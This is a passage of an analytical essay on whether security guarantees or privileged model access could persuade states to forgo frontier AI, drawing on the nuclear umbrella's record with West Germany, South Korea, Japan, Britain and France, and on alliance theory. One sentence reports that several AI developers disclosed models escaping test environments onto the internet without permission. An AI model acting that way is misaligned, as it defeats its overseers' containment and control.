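# Security alliances and extended deterrence as an inducement to forgo frontier AI

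## What the question is and what the nuclear comparison claims

Extended deterrence is a state's threat to retaliate, if need be with nuclear weapons, against an attack on its ally. When the threat is nuclear, it is often called a nuclear umbrella. Since the early Cold War, the United States has extended this protection to its European NATO allies, Japan and South Korea. Several of these countries had the industry and scientists to build a bomb but did not, partly because of the umbrella. Whether a similar arrangement could work for artificial intelligence is an open question. A strong ally might offer protection, or early and generous access to its best AI models, to a state that agrees not to develop such models itself.

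The umbrella works by influencing a would-be attacker, who weighs the gain from attacking against the likelihood and severity of retaliation. A state with its own arsenal can threaten retaliation itself, while a state under the umbrella relies on a guarantor, a stronger ally that promises to protect it. Retaliating might bring nuclear weapons down on the guarantor's own cities, so both the attacker and the ally have reason to wonder whether the guarantor would do it. Guarantors have spent decades trying to settle that doubt with treaties, garrisons and, in some countries, nuclear weapons kept on the ally's soil under the guarantor's control. The ally does not need its own bomb programme, but it leaves a decision about its survival to a foreign leader.

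The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is separate from the alliances. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and bars them from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone else. Every other party promises not to make or receive nuclear weapons and opens its civil nuclear plants to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, these parties keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty does not commit anyone to defend a country that has given up nuclear weapons. West Germany renounced them under the NPT and relied on NATO for protection, but NATO's founding treaty has no clause about members' weapons programmes.

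### What forgoing frontier AI would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few private companies make them, chiefly American ones such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Chinese firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek some way behind. Training a model takes a very large number of specialised chips and produces a file of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer. Some developers publish the weights, and these models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights private and let customers use the model through their servers.

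Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States, China and others are investing heavily in AI because it can greatly amplify a state's power. Governments also fear depending on other countries for it. After a US directive of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicted a stronger push for "AI sovereignty" in its commentary *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A group of British firms had just announced plans for a sovereign frontier model, and the European Commission had proposed a law to expand the computing infrastructure behind such models. RUSI doubts that any of this will bring real independence.

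A state that forgoes frontier AI agrees that nobody will train a model at or near the frontier under its jurisdiction, though it can still use models made elsewhere. Most countries would give up nothing by agreeing, because they lack the chips, money or people to train such a model. A guarantor would gain something only from the states that could train one, of which there are perhaps a dozen, most likely including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea.

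The promise can also cover more than training. A state that trains nothing might still keep a partner's model weights in its own data centres, where nobody abroad can switch the model off. If it also agrees to hold no weights, it has to use the developer's servers, and the developer or its government can end that access at any time. A still stricter promise would be to run only the partner's model, which rules out Chinese open-weight models and every other supplier. After falling out with its partner, a government that holds the weights keeps its current model but misses the next one, while a government that relies on the partner's servers can lose all access within hours.

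By this measure the NPT is fairly strict, since it forbids non-nuclear states to make or receive the weapon. But unlike a non-nuclear state, which does not get to use its ally's bomb, a state that has forgone frontier AI could use its ally's model every day.

The word "frontier" makes the promise hard to draft. The definition above is relative, so the threshold rises every year, and a state could keep its word while training what counted as a frontier model two years ago. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, uses a definition from the regulatory literature based on danger, which covers highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. That threshold stays roughly fixed while chips improve, so more states could afford to cross it over time, and the promise would become more restrictive. The NPT's drafters had an easier task because a device either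 produces a nuclear explosion or does not.

### Two offers, and when they are inducements

The guarantor can offer two things. One is protection, the traditional alliance promise, perhaps widened to cover attacks an enemy carries out with AI. The other is privileged access, meaning use of a partner's technology earlier, more fully or on better terms than others get.

Protection or access is an inducement only if it depends on the state's restraint. If it would continue even after the state trained a frontier model, it is a gift. Only the difference between what a state gets for holding back and what it would get regardless counts as a reward. Britain tested a bomb in 1952 and France in 1960, and both stayed under the American guarantee. A gift can still help, because a state that already feels safe has less reason to build, but it gives the provider no leverage over a state that builds anyway.

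South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, dropped budding weapons programmes under intense American pressure, according to a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* (reprinted in Russian by Minval Politika). Washington backed the pressure with alliance guarantees, access to markets and a threat to end military support if they refused. That is an inducement in the full sense, but it is hard to tell apart from a threat, because making a benefit conditional when an ally already has it mostly means threatening to take it away.

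Access to AI does not yet work like this. Companies sell ordinary use of their models to paying customers and grant deeper use to selected groups, as Anthropic does in Project Glasswing, which gives defenders a strong model for finding flaws in their own systems. The companies set these tiers case by case, and RUSI describes no tier that depends on a government's promise not to train models. To use access as an inducement, a guarantor would have to offer more than a good customer can already buy and be willing to cut off an ally's access.

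No state seems to have accepted such a bargain. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI governance, describes proposals of this general type, including "NPT+", which would allow a limited spread of advanced AI together with rules of use and shared benefits, and "Chips for Peace", which would share benefits among members and deny chips to states outside. She reports no government that has signed up to either. The governments in RUSI's commentary are moving towards models of their own, and those that cannot reach the frontier are adapting open-weight models, as Singapore's national programme does with Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore is doing this without an inducement from another state, so it is not an example of the bargain. Neither author was looking for secret agreements, and two governments could keep an assurance private, so the lack of reported cases only suggests that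 no such bargain exists.

### Who compares AI to the bomb

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for the defence outlet War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) notes that analysts have likened AI to more than fifty things, and that the nuclear comparison seems to have become the most popular. Her examples include a congressional commission that called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach advanced AI first, and an energy secretary who spoke in 2025 of "Manhattan Project 2". Heads of AI companies also make the comparison. Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has compared himself to the physicist Leo Szilard, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff, and Sam Altman of OpenAI often brings up the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI.

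These speakers draw different comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. The call for a Manhattan Project treats AI as a race to win, as the bomb was, while Altman's comparison is about inspection. Kluth's Bloomberg column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, describes a game of chicken between Washington and Beijing. Hatz groups the scholarly comparisons under four headings: the early history of the technology, security strategy, international institutions, and safety rules at home. Alliance guarantees have no heading, which is odd because they may have done much to keep states from building nuclear weapons. The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that pressure and persuasion by the superpowers often restrained states more than international institutions did.

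When applied to alliances, the nuclear comparison depends on four claims: states want the dangerous technology mainly to be safe, an ally can make them safe by other means, the ally can see whether they keep their promise to forgo it, and they value the ally's help enough to keep that promise. The general objections to the nuclear analogy were mostly aimed at treaties and inspectorates, but several also apply to these claims.

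The strongest objection to the nuclear comparison concerns motive. A nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Hatz finds this objection in several critics, including Klyman and Piliero (2024) in *AI and the A-bomb*. If it is right, a security guarantee addresses only the part of a state's desire for frontier AI that comes from fear, so a promise to defend Japan would not help a Japanese software company.

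An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, contains a partial reply, though it presents the point as a further limit to the analogy. Hiroshima changed world politics at once, and extended nuclear deterrence followed soon after. General-purpose technologies such as electricity take years or decades to spread, and the essay cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding for the view that a state's ability to absorb them often matters more than its ability to invent them. To the extent that this holds for AI, a state that only uses a partner's models gives up less than it fears.

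Verification is also a real problem for the bargain, because an inducement that depends on restraint needs some way to check the restraint. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, contrasts uranium, which inspectors can count, with AI models, which people can copy, move and adapt. The Modern War Institute essay describes how Washington learned of the first Soviet test: weather aircraft with special paper filters picked up radioactive samples over the following days and weeks, and even then some senior officials refused to believe it. The essay predicts no comparable way to detect when a rival reaches superintelligence. The problem is probably smaller between friends than between rivals, because an ally may let the inspectors in. Hatz also cites work by Mauricio Baker, which holds that checking could become about as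 manageable as it was for nuclear arms control if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods early enough.

Companies build frontier AI, whereas states built nuclear weapons. The critics usually raise this difference to explain why regulation lags, but it also complicates an alliance bargain for both sides. A government that renounces nuclear weapons mainly binds itself, but one that renounces frontier AI has to bind its firms, and the guarantor has to make sure that its own firms keep serving the ally. Gibbons points out that company heads, who answer to investors and not to voters, decide whether to release models. She also contrasts the custody that nuclear states keep over their weapons with an AI business that depends on rapid, wide distribution. This second difference helps the bargain, because it allows a guarantor to offer access to AI. The nuclear umbrella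 included no equivalent offer, and the nearest nuclear precedent is Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" plan of 1953, under which states could have nuclear technology if they gave up using it for weapons.

Fear of frontier AI is also absent, or at least weaker than fear of nuclear weapons. The *Foreign Affairs* essay notes that AI has had no Hiroshima. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that models got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission. These incidents alarmed Washington, but they are remote from most people's lives and have done no large-scale damage. A government that sees little danger in frontier AI will want more in return for forgoing it.

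The same essay doubts that the nuclear record is a success of deliberate policy. President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and today there are nine. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil stopped after turning to democracy. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to build the bomb anyway. This is mixed evidence for anyone hoping to copy the nuclear umbrella. It gives alliances more credit than the textbook account does, but it also suggests that guarantees work on governments that were already open to persuasion.

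Some critics object to the nuclear comparison more broadly. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's centre for international security (CISAC), argues that AI is better compared to nuclear winter, whose effects cascade slowly and uncertainly through global systems, than to all-or-nothing nuclear war. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the non-proliferation framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks and should come first.

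Hatz defends the analogy against most of these objections. She argues that scholars mainly use it in ways that do not need the two technologies to be alike. They use it to supply concepts such as deterrence, to show what failed, and to make bold proposals thinkable. That is a fair defense of those uses. But the claim that a guarantee could get a state to give up frontier AI is a prediction about what will work, and Hatz accepts that carrying a policy directly from one field to the other requires close similarity. The differences between nuclear technology and AI therefore matter here and need to be examined case by case.

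One of the failures Hatz discusses bears on any such offer. In 1946 the United States proposed, in the Baruch Plan, that all nations hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union refused. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to secure American dominance, and that rivals will not find a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. An ally may mind this less than a rival would, but a request from the United States that its allies leave frontier AI to American companies would also lock in one country's lead.

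## How the nuclear umbrella kept allies from building the bomb

More than thirty states have begun nuclear weapons programmes, but only ten got a bomb, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2023). One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. Alliances with nuclear-armed states are one of the usual explanations for why so few succeeded, along with American pressure, the difficulty of running such a programme and a strong norm against the weapons.

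Twelve of 27 states under American protection still explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, according to Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), whose count Miller (2016) cites with approval in *Article Review 50*. The twelve include West Germany, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and France, all of which hosted large numbers of American troops as well as American nuclear weapons. Britain and France built the bomb, and the other three stopped their efforts.

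### Protection and pressure

In one account, an ally's protection is a substitute for the bomb. A state wants nuclear weapons to deter an enemy it cannot otherwise hold off. If an ally already deters that enemy, the state can avoid the expense, the diplomatic trouble and the risk of being attacked before the weapon is ready. Monteiro and Debs (2014) give a version of this account in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*. In their theory, only very powerful states, and weak states without an ironclad guarantee, come to see the bomb as essential to their security.

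Gerzhoy thinks that protection alone is not enough to keep an ally from building the bomb. An ally with dangerous neighbours can never be sure what its guarantor will do in ten years, so it has reason to want both the guarantee and a bomb in reserve. To stop the ally from building one, the guarantor has to threaten to abandon it if it continues its nuclear programme and promise to stay if it gives the programme up. Political scientists call this alliance coercion. In Gerzhoy's account, it succeeds when the ally depends heavily on the guarantor's forces. A guarantor can also threaten to cut off other support, such as reactor fuel or loans for power stations.

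A protected state without a bomb fits either account, because a threat to withdraw protection only works on an ally that values it. The accounts differ over what the guarantor has to do. If protection is enough, the guarantor can provide it generously and wait for the ally to show restraint. If pressure is also needed, the guarantor has to discover the weapons programme, risk a quarrel with the ally, and persuade it that protection might end if the programme continues but will last if the programme stops. This is difficult because a very convincing threat to leave gives the ally another reason to build.

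### What the statistics show

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, classified countries' progress towards a nuclear weapon into three stages. They used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country takes a step in a given year if it has not already done so, and multinomial logit, which estimates how likely a country is to be at each stage. They found that proliferation was strongly associated with external threats, the level of economic development, weak ties to the world economy and the lack of a great-power guarantee.

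It is less clear whether a guarantee prevents a state from starting a programme or only from finishing one. Narang (2014), in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work*, interprets the results of Singh and Way and of Jo and Gartzke (2007) as showing that a defence pact with a nuclear power makes a state less likely to acquire the bomb. Neither pair found a statistically significant link between such a pact and a state's decision to pursue the bomb. Gerzhoy's theory predicts this pattern, because protected states would start programmes and then drop them under pressure.

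Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a statistical analysis with a case study of South Korea and concluded that guarantees significantly reduce the inclination to proliferate. According to Narang, their result holds for exploring, pursuing and acquiring the weapon. But he also cites Fuhrmann (2009) and Müller and Schmidt (2010), who found that protected states were more likely to start a programme or acquire a bomb. Narang attributes the disagreement partly to scholars' different choices of countries, years and techniques, and partly to very wide margins of error. The estimated effect of a guarantee is usually negative, but often too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

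The type of commitment may matter more than whether one exists. In *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, Reiter (2014) found strong evidence that nuclear weapons stationed in an ally's country reduce its motive to proliferate, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that stationed troops do. Narang studied defence pacts from 1950 to 2001 and found that allies spent less on defence and were less likely to pursue a bomb when their pacts spelled out precisely when the obligation applied and set up more joint military institutions. He argues that such pacts are costly to negotiate and run, so accepting one signals that the guarantor means to keep its word.

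These findings rest on a small number of cases, so the coding of each country matters. Gerzhoy points out that many datasets leave out West Germany's nuclear ambitions. A protected state that wanted the bomb is therefore counted as one that did not, which makes the guarantee look more effective than it was. Narang gives Taiwan and South Korea as examples of allies that did not pursue nuclear weapons, though both started programmes. A later study used several statistical techniques to test 31 variables that scholars had linked to proliferation, and found that few explain the pattern well and even fewer help predict it.

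Selection bias is a further problem. Guarantors tend to protect states with dangerous neighbours, which also have the most reason to want a bomb. In an invented example, a threatened state has a 40% chance of starting a programme without protection and a 20% chance with it, while a safe state has a 10% chance. If the guarantor protects every threatened state and no safe one, programmes will appear in 20% of protected states and 10% of unprotected ones. Protection would seem to double the risk, although it halved the risk for the states that received it. Scholars can correct for this only as far as they can measure how threatened each state felt. The bias can also run the other way, if a guarantor mainly protects states that were unlikely to build a bomb anyway.

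Selection also makes threats look less effective than they are. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014), which studied a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, found that American sanctions since the late 1970s had deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but had not halted programmes already under way. Leaders who depended on the United States for security or trade could foresee the punishment and never began, so the only states left to punish were isolated ones with little to lose. In 1976 Washington began to make military and economic support conditional on nuclear restraint. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile.

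The timing alone is weak evidence, because the NPT came into force in 1970 and could explain part of the decline. Miller's better evidence is that the states most dependent on the United States showed more restraint. But American protection could explain part of that restraint too, since the states that depend on the United States for security are mostly the ones it protects.

### West Germany

West Germany is the hardest case for the view that the nuclear umbrella kept allies from building the bomb. In 1954, as part of the settlement that brought the country into NATO, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make nuclear weapons on its soil. The promise did not cover weapons made elsewhere, and in 1957 and 1958 his defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, discussed joint development with France and Italy. Charles de Gaulle ended the project after he returned to power in France.

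Miller describes Washington's commitment to Bonn as perhaps the strongest in American history. Besides signing a formal treaty and stationing hundreds of thousands of troops, Washington kept nuclear weapons in West Germany and gave West German soldiers physical access to them. Monteiro and Debs's theory implies that a state with this much protection should not want a bomb, but Bonn worried that the protection might not last. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, which showed that its missiles could reach American cities. This deepened European doubts that the United States would retaliate (van Hooft 2026, *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*). Any escalation would also certainly destroy German territory, so West Germany could not accept complete dependence on Washington.

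American presidents were also undecided about whether allies should have nuclear weapons. Dwight Eisenhower thought it fair for some allies to have them, and saw this as a way to bring American troops home. His administration and the two that followed considered several ways to share nuclear weapons with Europeans. The best known was the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several countries, none of which could have fired the missiles alone. It would have given West Germany a stake in the weapons and a say in their use without a national arsenal.

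The Soviet Union objected to anything that brought Germans close to controlling nuclear weapons, other allies were lukewarm, and Lyndon Johnson's administration gave the project up. Miller notes that this badly undermined American assurances and led Bonn to consider nuclear weapons again. American troops were still in West Germany, so its leaders seem to have wanted some share in control as well as protection. Miller mainly criticizes Gerzhoy's theory for not specifying how many troops, or what kind of consultation, will reassure an ally.

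American pressure on West Germany was plain. In January 1963 Adenauer signed a friendship treaty with de Gaulle, who was building a French nuclear arsenal and resisting American leadership in Europe. The Kennedy administration made its anger clear, and the West German parliament ratified the treaty only after adding a preamble that reaffirmed the tie to NATO. Gerzhoy, examining 1954 to 1969, concludes that American threats of abandonment, together with assurances, made West Germany give up its nuclear ambitions. Miller finds the evidence convincing. He suggests that West German leaders first pursued nuclear weapons because the United States was not yet known for punishing proliferation, so they did not expect such harsh treatment.

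As a substitute for the fleet, the final settlement gave West Germany a place in NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group, where European members could see and discuss American nuclear plans. The French research institute Ifri (2017) shows from the negotiating record that American and Soviet diplomats worked closely on the text of the NPT and made sure it permitted the existing arrangement of American weapons on allied soil. West German politicians still fought over the treaty. Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*, recounts that Strauss, by then finance minister, feared that Germany would be "boxed in", while the foreign minister, Willy Brandt, led the supporters. American policy had given West Germany strong reasons not to build a bomb, but it signed only after the September 1969 election brought in a new government with Brandt as chancellor.

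### South Korea and Japan

In 1969 Richard Nixon told Asian allies that they would have to do more for their own defence, and in 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from South Korea. The 1953 defence treaty stayed in force, but President Park Chung-hee's government soon began a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside a build-up of conventional forces. It also negotiated to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. That plutonium can be used in new fuel or in a bomb.

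Washington pressed both France and South Korea to abandon the sale of a reprocessing plant. American officials told Seoul that the plant would put the wider relationship at risk, including help with its nuclear power stations, and Seoul cancelled the purchase in early 1976. Jimmy Carter's plan to withdraw the remaining American ground troops then revived South Korea's fear of abandonment, and he suspended the plan in 1979. Some weapons-related research seems to have continued in South Korea until the early 1980s.

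The South Korean case supports both accounts. Bleek and Lorber use South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s as evidence that guarantees restrain allies, and it did start its programme when the American guarantee looked weaker. Miller uses the case as evidence that sanctions work, and South Korea did stop when the United States threatened to take away things it could not replace. Most plausibly, a loss of confidence in American protection set off the programme, and dependence on the United States ended it. Taiwan, which was also under severe threat and dependent on the United States, gave up its programme for similar reasons.

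Japan is less useful as evidence. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, Prime Minister Sato Eisaku told American officials that Japan might need a bomb too, and President Johnson answered by reaffirming American protection. In 1967 Sato announced that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them in. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but ratified it only in 1976, after obtaining terms that protected its civil nuclear industry. The guarantee clearly mattered to Sato, but Japan might have forgone the bomb even with a much weaker ally, because its people remembered Hiroshima and Nagasaki and hated nuclear weapons, and its neighbours would have reacted badly.

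### Britain and France

Britain and France built the bomb and kept it, even though NATO's founding treaty covered them as well as West Germany. Narang attributes this to the same doubts about American retaliation. This explanation fits France better than Britain. British ministers decided to build a bomb in January 1947, two years before NATO existed, so doubts about the alliance cannot have started the programme, though they may have helped to keep it going.

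The French programme grew during the 1950s, when France already had the American guarantee. In the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States forced Britain and France to abandon a military operation in Egypt, which convinced many in Paris that French and American interests could diverge badly. According to Badalassi and Gloriant, France increasingly asserted its independence after 1959 and left NATO's integrated military command in March 1966, while West Germany drew closer to the Americans and British. They call France's belief that it had fully recovered its independence partly illusory. West Germany, divided and without a bomb, saw its dependence as a matter of survival.

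This contrast fits Gerzhoy's emphasis on military dependence. West Germany faced Soviet armies across its border, so American troops were irreplaceable. France lay behind West Germany, and the United States could hardly defend West Germany while leaving France exposed, so a threat to abandon France would have been difficult to carry out. Narang's theory about the design of alliances explains the contrast less well, since the same treaty covered all three countries.

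Washington also came to accept the British and French programmes. It later sold Britain missiles and secretly gave France technical help in the 1970s, according to *Friendly Proliferation*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Other allies could see that a state that succeeded in building a bomb might escape punishment. The American threat had the most influence on states that were still some way from a weapon.

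### How much credit alliances deserve

Alexander Lanoszka calls the relationship between alliances and nuclear weapons "hardly linear" in Japan Up Close's *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War*. He accepts that a guarantee discourages attackers and so gives allies a reason to abstain. But his book *Atomic Assurance* (2018), which covers many of these cases, credits alliances with less restraint than most accounts do. He argues that keeping an ally from starting a programme is easier than stopping one under way, and that American coercion mattered less than Gerzhoy claims. In his account, economic and technological reliance on the United States worked best to restrain allies that had already started.

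Lanoszka also argues that local conventional forces are crucial to making the nuclear promise believable, which conflicts with Reiter's finding that stationed troops have no measurable effect. Both could be right if long-standing garrisons do little to reassure allies but withdrawals alarm them, as one did in South Korea. Van Hooft, citing Lanoszka, similarly says that allies came to read any movement of American forces between regions as a sign that Washington was about to leave. A comparison between countries with and without American troops could easily miss the effect of such movements.

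A believable guarantee may even increase interest in nuclear weapons. A survey experiment in Britain found little sign that people treat American protection as a substitute for their own arsenal. Instead, credible guarantees made respondents fear that the United States would drag them into one of its wars, and increased their support for investing in British nuclear forces. Allies weigh this fear of entrapment against the fear of abandonment. Reiter similarly argues that a threatened state may refuse to host foreign nuclear weapons because they could pull it into a conflict it wants to avoid. The British result is limited because respondents were supporting a nuclear force that already exists, and because public opinion is only one influence on a decision that governments have usually made in secret. Still, it weakens the assumption that a stronger guarantee always reduces demand for an independent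 arsenal.

### The umbrella in 2025 and 2026

The United States still offers extended nuclear deterrence, but allies trust it less. In its 2026 National Defense Strategy, the administration kept the nuclear promise to NATO but told Europeans to take responsibility for conventional defence, and it ranked Europe third among regions, behind the Western Hemisphere and the Indo-Pacific. Van Hooft argues that a smaller American presence also weakens the nuclear promise, because the United States would have less at stake in a war. He also lists the events that rattled allies. In 2025 the administration ended aid to Ukraine and imposed tariffs on friends and rivals. In the first months of 2026 it declared its intention to acquire Greenland, a territory of its ally Denmark, by any means necessary. It went to war with Iran alongside Israel without notifying allies, then scolded them for not sending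 ships and threatened to leave NATO.

An anonymous survey gives some idea of how such signals affect allied interest in the bomb. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 officials and experts from sixteen European NATO members rated their support for a national nuclear weapon on a scale from one to five. The average was 1.9. It rose to 2.35 when they imagined that the United States had announced it would not defend their country or would withdraw its troops. It rose to 2.18 when they imagined that the American president had made defence conditional on higher military spending, and to 2.06 when they imagined only that their own country had doubled its defence budget.

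These changes are modest. Even after imagining abandonment, the average respondent remained opposed. Yet most respondents named the American alliance as the main reason their government was not pursuing nuclear weapons. The results also suggest that a conditional threat does less harm than a plain announcement of departure, as a guarantor that wants to use alliance coercion would hope. But the threat in the survey concerned defence spending, not a weapons programme, and the respondents answered before the shocks of 2025 and 2026.

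Interest in a national bomb is greater in South Korea, where polls have found majority support for years. According to CSIS, President Yoon Suk-yeol brought the question to the presidential level in 2023 when he spoke of his country's capacity to build one. In the Washington Declaration a few months later, the United States promised closer consultation on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. The agreement resembles the bargain with West Germany on a smaller scale, and it calmed the debate without ending it. The polls probably overstate the chance of a bomb, since respondents do not face the sanctions or the loss of American support that a government would.

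Opinion in Washington has also shifted. CSIS interviewed 42 American experts from think tanks and universities about "friendly proliferation", the idea that the United States might allow or help some allies to build the bomb. Forty said that their circles discuss it often, 19 said that views of it had become more favourable over the past five or ten years, and 21 opposed it. Elbridge Colby, who once argued that the balance of power against China should sometimes come before non-proliferation, has said since taking a senior Pentagon post that the United States would "strenuously oppose" proliferation, particularly in Europe. Still, open debate weakens American threats against allies that start a weapons programme, because an ally that expects Washington to acquiesce has less to fear. Several of the experts cited a 1965 argument by William Foster, then head of the American arms control agency,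 that an ally with its own bomb no longer has to listen to the United States.

France could also help guarantee Europe's security. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced a doctrine of "forward deterrence", with a larger French arsenal and exercises with several allies. France, Britain and Germany now coordinate bilaterally on deterrence. For Germany or Poland, this could replace some of the reassurance that Washington no longer supplies, removing a reason to build their own bomb. It would also weaken an American threat to leave. Van Hooft does not expect a rush to the bomb, since a weapons programme would be hard to hide. He expects more states to prepare quietly, and many to buy precise long-range conventional weapons that could later carry nuclear warheads.

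### When the umbrella worked

The umbrella restrained allies most reliably when they faced an enemy they could not handle alone and had no other protector. West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan were in this position, and France was too, but to a lesser extent. Their dependence made them want American protection and let Washington threaten to withdraw it. The guarantor also had to prove its commitment with more than a treaty. West Germany wanted a say in nuclear planning, and South Korea started its programme soon after a US troop withdrawal weakened its confidence in the written promise.

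Timing mattered as much. Washington stopped South Korea before it had a reprocessing plant, but never made Britain or France give up finished weapons. If Lanoszka and Miller are right that preventing proliferation is easier than reversing it, a similar offer for frontier AI would have to reach allies before their companies are established. Some, such as France's Mistral, are already training large models.

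Restraint also depended on what the ally's own politicians wanted. Brandt was ready to sign the NPT, and Sato had public support for renouncing the bomb. De Gaulle saw an independent arsenal as part of France's standing as a great power, which an American promise of protection could not provide.

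## Arms or allies: a model of the choice

A threatened state can gain security by building weapons or by finding an ally whose weapons will protect it. Political scientists call this the arms-versus-allies tradeoff, and West Germany, South Korea and France all faced it over nuclear weapons. The two options have different drawbacks, and comparing them gives a rough condition under which a state would accept protection and forgo a weapon. Adding the economic value of AI to this condition shows how much larger the offer would have to be for a state to forgo frontier AI.

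### What arms and allies cost

No other government can withhold a state's own arms, but they cost money and take time to build. French military spending rose from 8.2% of national income in 1938 to 22.8% in 1939, according to figures Morrow (1993) cites in *Arms versus allies*, though the 1939 figure may include wartime spending. Germany still defeated France in 1940.

An alliance can give a state the backing of an existing arsenal as soon as both sides sign. Morrow argues that in exchange the state has to abandon interests that conflict with its ally's. Arming also provokes opposition at home from people who do not want to pay for an army, while allying provokes it from people who cared about the abandoned interest.

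Morrow builds on Michael Altfeld's *The Decision to Ally* (1984), in which a government values wealth and autonomy as well as security. It can gain security by spending wealth on arms or by giving up autonomy to an ally. It does best with a mix in which a little more security would require an equal sacrifice either way. If another army division would hurt more than a concession to the ally that adds as much security, the government should make the concession. Conybeare's *Arms Versus Alliances* compares this to a company's choice between borrowing money and selling shares. He concludes that a state should rely more on allies as arming becomes costlier at home or its military situation becomes riskier.

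Morrow's main case is how Austria and France responded to Prussia's rise in the 1860s. Theories that consider only power predict that the two would ally against it. In Morrow's account, they armed separately because this was politically easier for their governments. One obstacle to an alliance was that Austria held Venetia, which Napoleon III wanted Italy to have. Prussia then defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Leaders can therefore choose the option that is easiest at home and still leave their country unsafe.

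In a 1991 article discussed in Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*, Morrow argued that when allies are unequal, the weaker one receives security and the stronger one receives autonomy, meaning more freedom to change the world as it wishes. For example, the stronger ally might get military bases or influence over the weaker one's policies. The weaker ally's promise to forgo frontier AI would be a concession of this kind.

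Morrow tested his theory on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. He expected unequal alliances to last longer than equal ones because a weak ally can supply bases whether its own army grows or shrinks. Miyaoka finds that Japan fits this only in part. Japan has also contributed more and more to American security, by spending more on defence and letting its forces take on more tasks. Yet it has not taken back its concessions, and the area of American bases there barely changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s.

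A promise not to train frontier models would probably be less stable than an agreement on bases. The burden of hosting a base is about the same whether the host's economy is strong or weak, but an ally gives up more by keeping the AI promise as its own AI companies improve.

### Abandonment and entrapment

An alliance can also fail when a state needs it. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes how allies weigh the fear of abandonment against the fear of entrapment, terms Snyder credits to Michael Mandelbaum. A state that firmly supports its partner is less likely to be abandoned, but the partner may then take risks that could draw it into a conflict. Keeping its distance lowers that danger but may drive the partner away.

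The less dependent ally can usually make the other give more. Before 1914, France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, so France strengthened that alliance by promising more. Britain depended more on France than France did on Britain, and France got a firmer commitment from Britain.

Guarantors fear entrapment too. Critics have long suspected that the Baltic states might draw the United States into an unwanted war (Banka 2025, *Dangerous allies?*). *To Arm or to Ally?*, by Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper, calls the problem of protecting a client without being drawn into its wars the "patron's dilemma", and argues that because of it great powers offer alliances only to states whose interests closely match their own. A state that already agrees with the guarantor on most things gives up less by allying with it, so offers often go to the states that give up the least by accepting.

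A weaker ally can fear abandonment and entrapment at the same time. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Dilemma* shows this in South Korea's conduct during three crises between the United States and North Korea since the Cold War, when Seoul worked with its ally while also promoting peaceful alternatives and offering inducements to the North. According to *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, an unreliable ally brings the full risk of entrapment but smaller benefits, because it is more likely to desert.

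### Whether allies replace military spending

If allies are a substitute for arms, states that gain an ally should spend less on their armed forces. Earlier studies disagreed on whether they do. In *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, DiGiuseppe and Poast (2016) suspected that these studies had mixed reliable allies with unreliable ones, so they separated defence pacts with democracies from those with other states. They used 5,889 observations from 1950 to 2001, each covering one country in one year.

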